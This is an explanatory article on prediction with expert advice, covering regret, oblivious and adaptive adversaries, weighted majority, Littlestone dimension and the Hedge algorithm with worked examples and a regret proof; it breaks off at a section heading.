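# Sequential prediction with expert advice: choosing among experts when every expert's cost is revealed

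## How the protocol works and what it measures

Sequential prediction with expert advice is a model of repeated forecasting studied in game theory, decision theory and the theory of machine learning. An algorithm makes a series of predictions with no knowledge of the subject, but in each round it receives predictions from K experts. An expert may be a person, a statistical model or a fixed rule such as "always say rain"; the algorithm sees only the experts' predictions and their costs. Performance is measured by the difference between the algorithm's total cost after T rounds and that of the best expert. The theory concerns how small an algorithm can keep this difference, whatever the outcomes.

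### One round, then three

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, breaks a round into five steps.

1. An observation arrives, say this morning's air pressure and cloud maps.
2. Each of the K experts predicts the label, which is the unknown that the round is about (rain today, or no rain).
3. The algorithm picks one expert and adopts that expert's prediction.
4. The correct label comes to light, and with it the cost of every expert's prediction.
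5. The algorithm pays the cost of the expert it picked.

Although the observation is listed first, the algorithm can ignore it and rely only on the experts' records. The experts may still use the observation as much as they like.

The rain example comes from *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997). Each morning, every expert states a probability p of rain. That evening, each forecast's cost is the distance between p and the outcome, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.9 has a cost of 0.1 if it rains and 0.9 if it does not. The cost is also the probability that an expert would be wrong if they announced "rain" with probability p and "dry" otherwise. In the 1997 version, the algorithm may make its own forecast, such as a blend of the experts' forecasts, but here it has to pick one expert.

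Three days with three invented forecasters might go like this:

| Day | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Algorithm picks | Algorithm pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rain) | says 0.9, cost 0.1 | says 0.6, cost 0.4 | says 0.2, cost 0.8 | B | 0.4 |
| 2 (dry) | says 0.7, cost 0.7 | says 0.4, cost 0.4 | says 0.1, cost 0.1 | A | 0.7 |
| 3 (rain) | says 0.8, cost 0.2 | says 0.5, cost 0.5 | says 0.3, cost 0.7 | A | 0.2 |
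| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | | 1.3 |

The algorithm arbitrarily starts with B. It switches to A after A does well on the first day, and stays with A even after doing badly the next day. Its total cost is 1.3. The best expert, A, has a total cost of 1.0, so the regret is 0.3.

After the second day, nobody could have known which expert would finish best. A and B were tied at a total cost of 0.8, and C was at 0.9. If the third day had stayed dry, C would have finished first with 1.2 and A last with 1.6. The same three picks would then have had a total cost of 1.9, for a regret of 0.7.

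### Why a prediction task gives full feedback

On the first evening, the algorithm receives C's cost of 0.8 even though it did not follow C. This is called full feedback, and it requires three conditions that forecasting tasks usually meet.

Every expert must record a prediction before the label appears, so that anyone can look up what expert C predicted. An expert who made predictions only when chosen would leave gaps in the table.

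The algorithm also requires a known penalty function that does not change. If an expert forecasts a 0.2 chance of rain and it rains, the penalty is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the penalty were instead a client's annoyance at a bad forecast, nobody could calculate it for a forecast the client never received.

Finally, the day's label must not depend on which expert the algorithm followed that day. Rain meets this condition, but traffic may not. If a traffic service broadcasts a warning of a jam, so many drivers may take another road that the jam never forms. The forecast "clear road" is then scored as correct, even though it would have been wrong if the service had broadcast it.

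Slivkins gives a stock-market example that passes all three tests. An investor puts one dollar into one stock each morning and can see every stock's closing price that evening. One dollar is too little to move any price.

Once the conditions hold, the mathematics can leave out labels and forecasts. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, presents the game as a table of costs with a row for each expert and a column for each round. In each round, the algorithm picks a row, then sees the whole column and incurs the cost in its chosen row. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, point out that any guarantee that holds for every possible table of costs also holds for every forecasting task, because a forecasting task is one way of filling in the table.

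In many decisions, the algorithm sees only the result of the option it chose. A news site that runs one of ten headlines learns how many readers clicked on it, but cannot calculate how many would have clicked on the other nine. This is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The algorithm must try options that look poor in some rounds in order to learn about them, which weakens what it can guarantee. An algorithm with full feedback does not need this exploration because it sees the result of every option in every round.

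### Regret, and what it leaves out

Write c(t, e) for the cost of expert e in round t, and pick(t) for the expert whom the algorithm follows in that round. Then

Regret = Σₜ c(t, pick(t)) − minₑ Σₜ c(t, e).

The first sum is the algorithm's total cost, and the second term is the lowest total cost of any single expert. Most algorithms for this problem choose at random, so the guarantees usually concern expected regret, which is the regret averaged over the algorithm's random draws.

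How fast regret grows with the number of rounds, T, determines whether the algorithm's average cost approaches the best expert's. If regret grows like √T, a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds becomes 1,000 after a million, so the gap per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps shrinking toward zero. If regret grows in proportion to T, the gap per round stays the same.

The theory compares an algorithm's total cost with its experts' costs because it makes no assumption about where the labels come from, and so cannot guarantee a low total. Take any method for stating a probability of rain. Suppose the day is dry whenever the method says 0.5 or more, and it rains whenever the method says less. Every round then costs at least 0.5, so the total over T rounds is at least T/2. Ignoring the experts and saying 0.5 every day never costs more than T/2, so the best possible forecaster by worst-case total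 cost is one that learns nothing. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and their co-authors call this naive kind of worst-case analysis fruitless. Classical statistics avoids the problem by assuming that some stable random process produces the data, whereas Cesa-Bianchi and his co-authors still consider the worst case but measure the algorithm's cost relative to the experts'.

They expected the new measure, regret, to work because most sequences of rainy and dry days look like noise. The algorithm does badly on these sequences, but so do the experts, as long as there are not too many of them, so regret stays small. The hard sequences are those with a pattern that one expert has understood. On these, the algorithm has to notice quickly which expert is doing well and follow that expert.

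An algorithm with low regret can still forecast poorly, because regret only measures how well it does relative to the best expert on its panel. Suppose that three experts answer yes or no, and that each is wrong on 60 days out of 100. An algorithm with zero regret is then also wrong on 60 days, while tossing a fair coin would give 50 mistakes on average. The panel can be improved, for example by adding a fourth expert who always contradicts the first and is therefore wrong on only 40 days.

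The benchmark also keeps the same expert in every round. In the table above, following A, then C, then A would have given a total cost of 0.4, far below A's 1.0, so an algorithm that happened to make those picks would have had a regret of −0.6. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show how to set a stricter benchmark by treating each plan for switching between experts as an expert itself. With three experts and three rounds, there are 15 plans with at most one switch and 27 plans in all. The number of plans grows fast with T, and so does the computation in a naive implementation. They show that an algorithm's average cost can still approach that of the best plan, provided that the permitted number of switches grows more slowly than roughly T divided by its logarithm. Without such a limit, the best plan picks the expert with the lowest cost in every round, and no algorithm can guarantee to match that.

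### Who sets the labels

Whatever produces the labels and costs is usually called the "adversary", though it need not be hostile or even a person. The term is used because a guarantee has to hold even for the worst-case sequence of costs.

An oblivious adversary ignores what the algorithm does, as if it had filled in the whole cost table before the first round. It may also draw the table at random, in which case "best expert" can mean either the expert with the lowest total in the table drawn or the one with the lowest expected total beforehand. Regret as defined above uses the first meaning. The second gives what Slivkins and others call pseudo-regret, which in expectation is never larger than regret, because the total of the best expert in hindsight is never higher than that of the expert chosen beforehand. An adaptive adversary can let today's costs depend on the algorithm's earlier picks.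 Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give weather as a case where the oblivious model is realistic and the stock market as an obvious case where it is not. Slivkins adds the example of a shop whose algorithm offers a discount on a new product. People who buy it grow to like it and tell their friends, so later customers are willing to pay the full price.

In either case, the adversary first fixes the round's costs, and then the algorithm makes its random draw without having seen them. The adversary may know the algorithm's full program and compute the probability of each pick, but it cannot know the result of the draw in advance.

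An algorithm can guarantee low regret only if the adversary sets each outcome without seeing the algorithm's random choice for that round. Suppose one expert always predicts rain and the other always predicts dry weather. If the algorithm is deterministic, an adversary can run the same program, predict its pick and choose the opposite weather, so the algorithm is wrong on all T days. Exactly one expert is wrong each day, so the better one is wrong on at most half of them, and the regret is at least T/2. If the algorithm instead tosses a fair coin after the weather is set, its chance of a mistake is one half whatever the weather. This does not guarantee low regret by itself (if it rains every day, the first expert is never wrong), but the adversary can no longer make every round a certain loss. Algorithms such as Hedge then give higher probability to the experts with better records. An adversary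 who saw the random choice before setting the weather could again make any algorithm wrong every day. Ruling this out is a mild assumption for most forecasting tasks, since the weather does not depend on the algorithm's random numbers.

### When the record misleads

With an adaptive adversary, the best expert on the observed record may not be the one who would have done best if the algorithm had always followed him, because the algorithm's own picks helped shape the observed costs. Slivkins describes a case in which option 2 looks much better as long as the algorithm keeps choosing option 1, but if the algorithm had always chosen option 2, option 1 would have been better.

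In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) object that ordinary regret compares the algorithm with an impossible player, one who follows a single expert throughout while the adversary keeps reacting to the algorithm's picks. They propose policy regret instead, which is the algorithm's total cost minus the total cost of following the best single expert from the start, with the adversary reacting to that expert's picks.

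Ordinary regret can be zero when policy regret is close to its maximum. Suppose every expert has cost 0 in the first round. If the algorithm picks expert A first, every expert has cost 1 in every later round; otherwise, every expert's cost stays at 0. After 100 rounds, an algorithm that began with A has a total cost of 99. Each expert's recorded costs also total 99, so the ordinary regret is zero. If the algorithm had followed expert B throughout, its total cost would have been 0, so its policy regret is 99. No algorithm can rule out this outcome, because the adversary can choose as A whichever expert the algorithm is most likely to pick first. Full feedback doesn't help, because the algorithm makes its first pick before any costs are revealed.

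Ordinary regret can even reward the wrong behaviour. Arora and his co-authors imagine an algorithm that finds a choice that always leads the adversary to set every choice's cost to 1 in the next round. By repeating that choice, the algorithm keeps its regret from growing, because the alternatives it is compared with also have a recorded cost of 1 in each of those rounds.

The damage is limited if the adversary reacts only to the last m picks. Arora and colleagues take an algorithm that learns only from the costs of its own picks and make it keep each pick for a whole batch of rounds. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary is reacting only to the current expert, so the remaining rounds show the costs of following that expert consistently. If an algorithm with ordinary regret of √J over J rounds plays a million rounds in batches of 100, and the adversary remembers one pick, their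 bound on policy regret is about 20,000. The ordinary regret without batching would have been 1,000. The bound is much larger, but it is still only 0.02 units per round.

Later work has largely accepted the criticism. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) states that ordinary regret is meaningful against oblivious adversaries but has no natural interpretation against adaptive ones. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) adopts policy regret as the natural benchmark for strategic opponents. Slivkins agrees that the best-observed expert is sometimes a poor benchmark, but finds it meaningful when the algorithm's picks barely affect the best expert's total, and useful in proofs and in the theory of repeated games.

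Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that if an algorithm's probabilities depend only on past outcomes and not on its own past picks, a bound on its expected regret against oblivious adversaries also holds against adaptive ones, with regret measured on the observed record. The bound needs only an added allowance for bad luck in the random draws. Over 10,000 rounds, with costs between 0 and 1, an allowance of about 152 is enough for the bound to hold with 99 per cent probability. Any other picks would have produced the same record of rain, so the bound also limits how much better the forecaster would have done by following any one expert throughout.

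### Origins

James Hannan, who proved the first result of this kind, was a US Army meteorologist in India and China during the Second World War. He sometimes made forecasts by searching old records for days like the present one and predicting whatever had usually followed (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010, *A Conversation with James Hannan*). His 1957 paper on repeated games gave a randomized strategy whose average cost approaches that of the best fixed choice. His bound on the total excess over that choice after T rounds grew like √T, but also in proportion to the number of choices. Later algorithms reduced that second factor to the square root of a logarithm. Few people noticed Hannan's work until computer scientists rediscovered it in the 1990s, and Gilliland and Ramamoorthi suspect that his cryptic style was partly to blame. Thomas Cover solved the case of two experts exactly in 1965.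 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth in 1989 and Vladimir Vovk in 1990 formulated the problem in terms of expert advice. In 1997 Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published Hedge, which the survey *Online Learning* (2018) describes as a direct generalization of Littlestone and Warmuth's method. According to Calder and Drenska (2026), in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, the field after Cover concentrated on algorithms with good worst-case guarantees, and exact optimal play for more than two experts remained unsolved for fifty years.

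## Yes/no predictions and the number of mistakes

The guarantees are easiest to see with only two labels, such as rain and no rain. A wrong prediction costs 1 and a correct one costs 0, so an algorithm's total cost is its number of mistakes. The algorithm can also predict the label that gets the most votes from the experts, without singling out one expert. This is the same as following any expert who voted for that label.

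### One expert who never errs

Suppose we know that one of the K experts will be right in every round, but not which one. The majority vote algorithm, or "halving", ignores every expert who has made a mistake and predicts the label that most of the remaining experts favour.

Slivkins proves that the algorithm makes at most log₂ K mistakes. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts were wrong too, and it drops them. The number of remaining experts starts at K and at least halves with each mistake, but it never falls below 1 because the perfect expert is never dropped. With K = 1,024, at most 512 experts remain after the first mistake, 256 after the second and one after the tenth. From then on the algorithm copies the perfect expert and makes no more mistakes, however long the game lasts.

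No algorithm can improve this bound by more than a constant factor. With 1,024 experts, each can predict a different one of the 1,024 possible yes/no sequences over the first ten rounds. Exactly one expert then predicts all ten labels correctly, whatever they are. An adversary can therefore make a deterministic algorithm wrong in all ten rounds and still keep the promise that one expert is perfect. If the algorithm chooses at random, the adversary can toss a fair coin for each label. Each prediction then has an even chance of being wrong, so the algorithm makes five mistakes on average over the ten rounds.

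### Lowering an expert's weight

Majority vote ignores an expert after one mistake, so it has nobody left to follow once every expert has made one, which usually happens quickly. Littlestone and Warmuth, in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1991), considered a forecaster who has reason to think that some member of a pool of prediction methods will do well, but does not know which one. Their algorithm only reduces an expert's influence after a mistake. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the algorithm predicts the label whose supporters have the larger total weight, then multiplies the weight of every wrong expert by 1 − ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

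Sauerwald's *Learning with Experts* works through an example with ten rounds, three experts and ε = 1/2. By the third round the weights are 1/2, 1 and 1/4, so the second expert outvotes the other two, and its prediction is correct. Over the ten rounds, the algorithm makes five mistakes and the best expert makes three.

The proof of the general bound tracks the experts' total weight, much as the earlier proof tracked the number of surviving experts. M is the number of mistakes the algorithm makes, and L is the number the best expert makes.

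1. The total weight starts at K and never rises.
2. When the algorithm errs, the experts who were wrong held at least half of the total weight. They lose a fraction ε of it, so the total shrinks to at most 1 − ε/2 of its previous value. After M mistakes it is at most K(1 − ε/2)^M.
3. The best expert alone still has a weight of (1 − ε)^L, and the total cannot be smaller than that.

Hence (1 − ε)^L ≤ K(1 − ε/2)^M. Taking logarithms and solving for M gives

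M ≤ [L ln(1/(1 − ε)) + ln K] / ln(1/(1 − ε/2)).

Two standard inequalities, ln(1/(1 − ε/2)) ≥ ε/2 and ln(1/(1 − ε)) ≤ ε/(1 − ε), turn this into the simpler bound that Slivkins states:

M ≤ (2/(1 − ε)) L + (2/ε) ln K.

A small ε brings the first factor close to 2 but makes the second term large, because the algorithm then takes a long time to stop listening to bad experts. For 1,024 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, the two bounds give these guarantees, rounded down to whole mistakes:

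| ε | Simple bound | Bound before simplifying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 183 | 176 |
| 0.37 | 100 | 79 |
| 0.61 | 125 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 415 | 88 |

The simple bound is lowest near ε = 0.37 and the bound from the full calculation near ε = 0.61, so tuning the algorithm with the simple bound gives a smaller penalty. Choosing ε with either bound requires a good guess at L before the game starts.

### The factor of two

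Even the lowest figure in the table is more than three times the best expert's 20 mistakes. Part of that excess comes from having so many experts, and that part matters less in a longer game. With the best ε, the guarantee is at most 2L + 2√(L ln K) + log₂ K. If the best of 1,024 experts makes 2,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 4,245, or 2.1 times the best expert's mistakes. The bound on the regret is still about 2,245, and it grows in proportion to the best expert's mistakes.

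No deterministic algorithm can remove the factor of 2. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves this with the previous section's two experts, one always predicting rain and the other always predicting dry weather. For any deterministic algorithm, there is a sequence of weather on which it errs every day, while the better expert errs on at most half the days.

Littlestone and Warmuth proved a slightly stronger lower bound of 2L + log₂ K. With 1,024 experts and L = 20, an adversary can force the algorithm to make that many mistakes in 50 rounds. For the first nine rounds, the experts who have made no mistakes split evenly and the adversary contradicts the algorithm, which leaves two experts with no mistakes. Those two then disagree with each other for 41 rounds while the adversary keeps contradicting the algorithm. Exactly one of them errs in each of these rounds,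 so one of them finishes with at most 20 mistakes, while the algorithm finishes with 50.

Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1994), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds by improving both. Their algorithm returns to plain majority vote, but replaces each expert with a set of variants, each of which reverses the expert's predictions in a different set of at most L rounds. One variant of the best expert is then perfect. To keep the number of variants from growing with the length of the game, the algorithm eliminates variants only in rounds where it makes a mistake itself, so the variants need to differ only in those rounds. An expert's weight is the number of its variants that remain. The algorithm makes at most q mistakes, where q is the largest whole number for which 2^q is no more than K times the number of ways to choose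 at most L of q rounds. For 1,024 experts and 20 mistakes by the best expert, q is 65, compared with 70 for the Weighted Majority Algorithm. They also proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than 54 mistakes in this case.

### What random choice gains

Choosing at random can reduce the number of mistakes, but by at most half. Any randomized algorithm can be turned into a deterministic one that always predicts the label the randomized one is more likely to choose. Whenever the deterministic version errs, the randomized one had at least an even chance of erring, so the randomized one makes at least half as many mistakes on average, or at least 27 in the example with 1,024 experts. The simplest randomized method keeps the weights of the Weighted Majority Algorithm but follows a single expert, drawn with probability proportional to weight. This is the yes/no form of Hedge,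 the subject of the next section, and it makes at most about 44 mistakes on average in the same example.

The gain is easiest to calculate when one expert is perfect. With 1,024 experts, a forecaster who follows a randomly chosen expert from those with no mistakes so far expects to make at most about 6.5 mistakes, compared with a worst case of 10 for majority vote. *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert* (Brânzei and Peres, 2018) describes a method that lowers the bound on expected mistakes to log₄ K for K experts, which is 5 in this example. When a share x of the remaining experts favours one label, and x is at least one half, the method predicts that label with probability 1 + log₄ x. This probability is 0.5 for an even split, 0.79 for a three-to-one majority and 1 when all the remaining experts agree.

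We can see why this works by tracking log₄ of the number of survivors, which starts at 5 and cannot fall below 0. If the majority is right, the algorithm's chance of a mistake is −log₄ x, and the logarithm falls by exactly that amount. If the minority is right, the chance of a mistake is 1 + log₄ x, and the logarithm falls by −log₄(1 − x), which is at least as large because x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4. The expected number of mistakes therefore cannot exceed 5. Against the adversary with the fair coin, it cannot be lower than 5 either.

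Brânzei and Peres then allow the best expert a few mistakes. If that number is small compared with log K, the optimal forecaster still makes only slightly more than log₄ K mistakes in expectation, however many labels there are. With 1,024 experts and a best expert who errs at most once, their bounds place the optimal expected number of mistakes between 6 and 8.6. The usual bound for exponential weights has a leading term of ln K instead of log₄ K, so it is about 39 per cent too high when the best expert makes so few mistakes.

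When the best expert errs more often, his own mistakes make up most of the total. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, determined how much randomizing helps for every K and L. The optimal expected number of mistakes is half the guarantee of the 1994 variants algorithm, plus a correction that grows no faster than the guarantee's square root. The correction cannot be a constant, even with two experts, which answers a question the 1994 paper left open. If the better of two experts makes up to 20 mistakes, the best deterministic algorithm makes up to 41, half of which is 20.5, and the best randomized one makes about 22.6 in expectation. The difference between 22.6 and 20.5 keeps growing as L does.

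### Rules as experts

A classifier is a rule that assigns yes or no to each observation. Learning one from a stream of examples is a problem of expert advice in which each candidate rule is an expert. When an observation arrives, each rule labels it, and once the correct label is known, the algorithm can check every rule against it.

Suppose a machine is faulty whenever a sensor reading reaches an unknown threshold, which is one of 1,024 possible values. The thresholds that fit past readings form a range, above every reading from a sound machine and no higher than any reading from a faulty one. A majority vote among them compares the new reading with the middle of this range, so it is a binary search and makes at most ten mistakes. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) credits Wolfgang Maass and György Turán with proving that binary search is optimal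 for threshold rules.

Counting the rules can overestimate how many mistakes are necessary. Suppose the machine is sound only while the reading stays within some band, and there are 800 possible readings. There are then 320,401 possible rules, including the one under which no reading is sound, so majority vote guarantees at most 18 mistakes. Daga and Ramu's exact formula gives 17. They also study the obvious method, which waits for the first reading inside the band and then runs a binary search for each end. For about half of all problem sizes below 100,000, an adversary can force this method to make one more mistake than necessary.

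### Infinitely many rules

If the threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many rules, so log₂ K gives no bound. No other method gives one either, because the adversary can always present a reading in the middle of the remaining range and contradict the prediction, and some thresholds will still fit every label so far.

Other infinite classes are easy to learn. Suppose exactly one item in an endless numbered series is defective, and each rule labels a different item as the defective one. An algorithm that predicts "not defective" until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake identifies the correct rule.

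In 1988 Nick Littlestone found the quantity that distinguishes these cases, the Littlestone dimension. It is defined using a tree of observations. The adversary presents the observation at the root, its label determines which of two observations comes next, and so on for d levels. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which, for every one of the 2^d sequences of labels, some rule in the class gets the whole sequence right. It is infinite for thresholds between 0 and 1, and 1 for the serial numbers.

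An adversary with a tree of depth d can walk down it, contradicting a deterministic algorithm at every step, and so cause d mistakes while some rule stays perfect. Littlestone also proved that when d is the dimension, the largest such depth, an algorithm can avoid making more than d mistakes. His Standard Optimal Algorithm, which Filmus and colleagues describe, keeps the set of rules that fit all the labels so far. Given a new observation, it splits the set into the rules that predict yes and those that predict no, then chooses the label of the part with the larger dimension, where majority vote would choose the part with more rules. The two parts cannot both have the same dimension as the whole set, because joining their trees under the new observation would make a tree one level deeper. Each mistake therefore leaves a set of lower dimension.

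The results so far assume that some rule is perfect. *Agnostic Online Learning*, by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, extended Littlestone's theory to classes in which every rule may err. Weighting methods need a finite list of experts, but a class may contain infinitely many rules. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) uses a construction that replaces these rules with a finite number of simulated learners. Each learner is a copy of an algorithm like Littlestone's, paired with a list of at most d rounds, and it learns only from the labels in those rounds. There is one learner for every possible list.

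One of these copies must do nearly as well as the best rule. On the rounds where the best rule is right, the labels fit a rule in the class, so an algorithm run on only those rounds and updated only after its own mistakes would err at most d times. Some copy has exactly the rounds of those mistakes as its list. That copy errs at most d times when the best rule is right and at most once in every other round, so it makes at most L + d mistakes.

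A game of 10,000 rounds with a class of dimension 2 needs about 50 million copies. If the best rule makes 1,000 mistakes, some copy makes at most 1,002, and random choice by weight, with a well-chosen ε, makes at most about 1,270 on average. A class of dimension 10 needs more than 10³³ copies, far too many to run, so the construction shows how few mistakes are possible but is not a practical algorithm. Filmus and colleagues showed that the lowest possible regret grows like √(Ld) + d, regardless of the number of rounds.

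### Altered inputs

Ashkezari applies these methods to a problem in which an adversary alters the inputs. Changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier fail. In each round of his game, the adversary shows the algorithm an altered input, the algorithm predicts a label, and the adversary then reveals the original and its label. A rule counts as correct only if it gives the right label for every permitted alteration of the original. He defines a version of Littlestone's tree in which each branching point holds two originals that the adversary could alter into the same input. When some rule is perfect, the optimal number of mistakes again equals the depth of the deepest tree. When no rule is perfect, the simulated learners give a regret of order √(Td log T), and it is not known whether the logarithm is necessary.

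He also considers an algorithm that is given K descriptions of the permitted alterations, one of which is correct, but is not told which. He creates one expert for each description, a learner that is optimal if that description is correct. The expert with the correct description makes at most d mistakes, where d is the dimension under that description, but there is no limit on how many the others may make.

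Since no expert is perfect, Ashkezari runs majority vote in phases. The algorithm eliminates experts as they err, and when none are left it reinstates them all and starts a new phase. A phase can end only after the expert with the correct description has erred in it, so at most d phases end. Ashkezari gives the total as (d + 1) log₂ K mistakes, but this omits the mistake that can eliminate the last expert in each finished phase. Including these mistakes raises the bound to (d + 1) log₂ K + d, which is 19 for 16 descriptions and d = 3. The bound holds even if the dimension under some of the wrong descriptions is infinite.

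## Arbitrary costs and the Hedge algorithm

The guarantee for weighted majority voting does not hold when costs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, because an adversary can assign a positive cost to one expert and zero to all the others. There may also be no majority, since ten experts can make ten different predictions. The algorithm therefore has to choose an expert instead of a label.

### Why predictable picks fail

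An adversary can predict every pick of a deterministic algorithm, as in the earlier example of rain and dry weather. With arbitrary costs, it can assign a cost of 1 to the chosen expert and 0 to all the others, so the algorithm's total cost over T rounds is T. Exactly one expert has a cost of 1 in each round, so the K experts' totals also add up to T, and the best expert's total is at most the average, T/K. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm's total is 10,000 and the best expert's is at most 1,000. As Slivkins points out, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than K between its cost and the best expert's.

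The most natural deterministic method is "follow the leader", which picks the expert with the lowest total cost so far. It can fail even on a simple sequence of costs fixed in advance. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one expert's costs are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The second expert leads by half a unit after the first round, then incurs a cost of 1 and falls half a unit behind. The first expert now leads and incurs a cost of 1 in the third round. This pattern repeats, so follow the leader incurs a cost of 1 in every round after the first. Over 100 rounds, its total cost is 99.25 if it splits the opening tie evenly, while the better expert's is 49.5. Random tie-breaking does not help, because there are no ties after the first round.

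Follow the leader performs very well when the costs are less adversarial. De Rooij and his co-authors prove that its regret is at most the number of times the lead changes. If each round's costs are independent draws from the same distribution, and one expert has the lowest average cost, that expert eventually takes the lead and keeps it, so the regret stops growing. The difficulty is to guard against the bad sequences while still using the experts' records.

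### How Hedge works

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, introduce their algorithm with the story of a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. In every race, he divides a fixed stake among them according to how well each has done so far. He hopes to finish the season with almost as much money as if he had given every stake to the luckiest friend.

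In Hedge, every expert starts with a weight of 1. Each round has three steps.

1. The algorithm divides each expert's weight by the total weight, which gives that expert's probability.
2. It draws one expert with these probabilities and follows that expert's prediction.
3. It sees every expert's cost and multiplies each weight by e^(−η × cost), where η is the learning rate.

An expert whose costs so far add up to C therefore has a weight of e^(−ηC), regardless of the order of the costs. When η is close to 0, the probabilities stay almost equal for a long time. When η is very large, nearly all the probability goes to the current leader, so Hedge behaves almost like follow the leader.

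The gambler splits his stake among his friends. His cost is the weighted average of their costs, which equals the expected cost of picking one friend at random with the same weights. Any guarantee on Hedge's expected cost therefore holds for his cost with certainty.

The table below shows Hedge running on invented costs for three experts over four rounds. The learning rate is ln 4, or about 1.39, so a cost of 1 divides a weight by four and a cost of 0.5 halves it.

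| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Probabilities | Costs | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1, 1/4 | 0.286, 0.571, 0.143 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.643 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.571, 0.286, 0.143 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1/4, 1/16, 1/8 | 0.571, 0.143, 0.286 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.357 |
| After round 4 | 1/4, 1/32, 1/32 | | Totals: 1, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.071 |

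In the second round, for example, the weights add up to 1.75, so B's probability is 1/1.75, or 0.571. B then has a cost of 1, and A becomes the favourite. Hedge's expected total cost is 2.07 and the best expert's is 1, so the expected regret is 1.07.

### Proof of the regret bound

The proof tracks the total weight, as the proofs for yes/no predictions did. Let W(t) be the total weight after round t, so W(0) = K. Let h(t) be Hedge's expected cost in round t, H the sum of these costs over all T rounds, and L the best expert's total cost. W(T) cannot be very small if L is small, or very large if H is large.

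1. **Lower limit.** The best expert alone has a weight of e^(−ηL) at the end, so W(T) ≥ e^(−ηL).

2. **Change in one round.** Each weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−η × cost), and each expert's share of the total weight is that expert's probability p(t, e). Hence W(t)/W(t−1) = Σₑ p(t, e) e^(−η c(t, e)). This is the average of e^(−η × cost) for an expert drawn by Hedge's own probabilities.

3. **Hoeffding's lemma.** If X is a random number between 0 and 1 with mean m, the average of e^(−ηX) is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8). The drawn expert's cost is such a number, with mean h(t), so W(t)/W(t−1) ≤ e^(−ηh(t) + η²/8).

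4. **Telescoping.** Multiplying these ratios over all T rounds cancels every total weight except the first and the last, which leaves W(T)/K ≤ e^(−ηH + η²T/8).

5. **Combining the limits.** Steps 1 and 4 give e^(−ηL) ≤ K e^(−ηH + η²T/8). Taking logarithms, dividing by η and rearranging gives

H − L ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The 8 in Hoeffding's lemma comes from a limit on variance. The logarithm of the average of e^(−ηX), as a function of η, has value 0 and slope −m at η = 0. Its second derivative at any η is the variance of X under some reweighted probabilities. Because X lies between 0 and 1, that variance is at most 1/4, the variance of a fair coin toss scored as 0 or 1. The function therefore exceeds its tangent at η = 0 by at most half of 1/4 times η², or η²/8.

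In the worked example, the final total weight is 0.3125, which lies between the lower bound of 0.25 from step 1 and the upper bound of 0.444 from step 4. The regret is 1.07, and the bound on it is 1.49.

The proof assumes only the range of the costs, so the bound holds even if an adversary sets them knowing the algorithm's current probabilities.

### Choosing the learning rate

The first term of the bound, (ln K)/η, is large when the algorithm takes too long to move its weight to good experts. The second, ηT/8, is large when it reacts too strongly to each round. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the two terms are:

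| η | (ln K)/η | ηT/8 | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230.3 | 12.5 | 242.8 |
| 0.02 | 115.1 | 25.0 | 140.1 |
| 0.043 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 107.3 |
| 0.1 | 23.0 | 125.0 | 148.0 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1,250.0 | 1,252.3 |

The sum is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at η = √(8 ln K / T). The bound is then

H − L ≤ √(T ln K / 2).

In the example, this bound is about 107 units, or 0.011 per round. If the best expert's cost averages 0.2, Hedge's expected average is at most 0.211. At this learning rate, a cost of 1 lowers an expert's weight by only 4 per cent, so no single round changes the weights much. Halving or doubling η from its best value raises the bound by a quarter, to 134.

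The number of experts has little effect on the bound. With a million experts instead of ten, it is 263 over 10,000 rounds. When both K and T are large, no algorithm can guarantee a lower leading term, as the next section shows.

Freund and Schapire also allow unequal starting weights. If these add up to 1 and an expert starts with weight w, then ln(1/w) replaces ln K in the bound on regret relative to that expert. Suppose one of the ten experts starts with half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally. At the same learning rate, the bound on regret relative to the first expert falls from 107 to 70, and the bound relative to any of the others rises to 121.

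### Why textbooks give different constants

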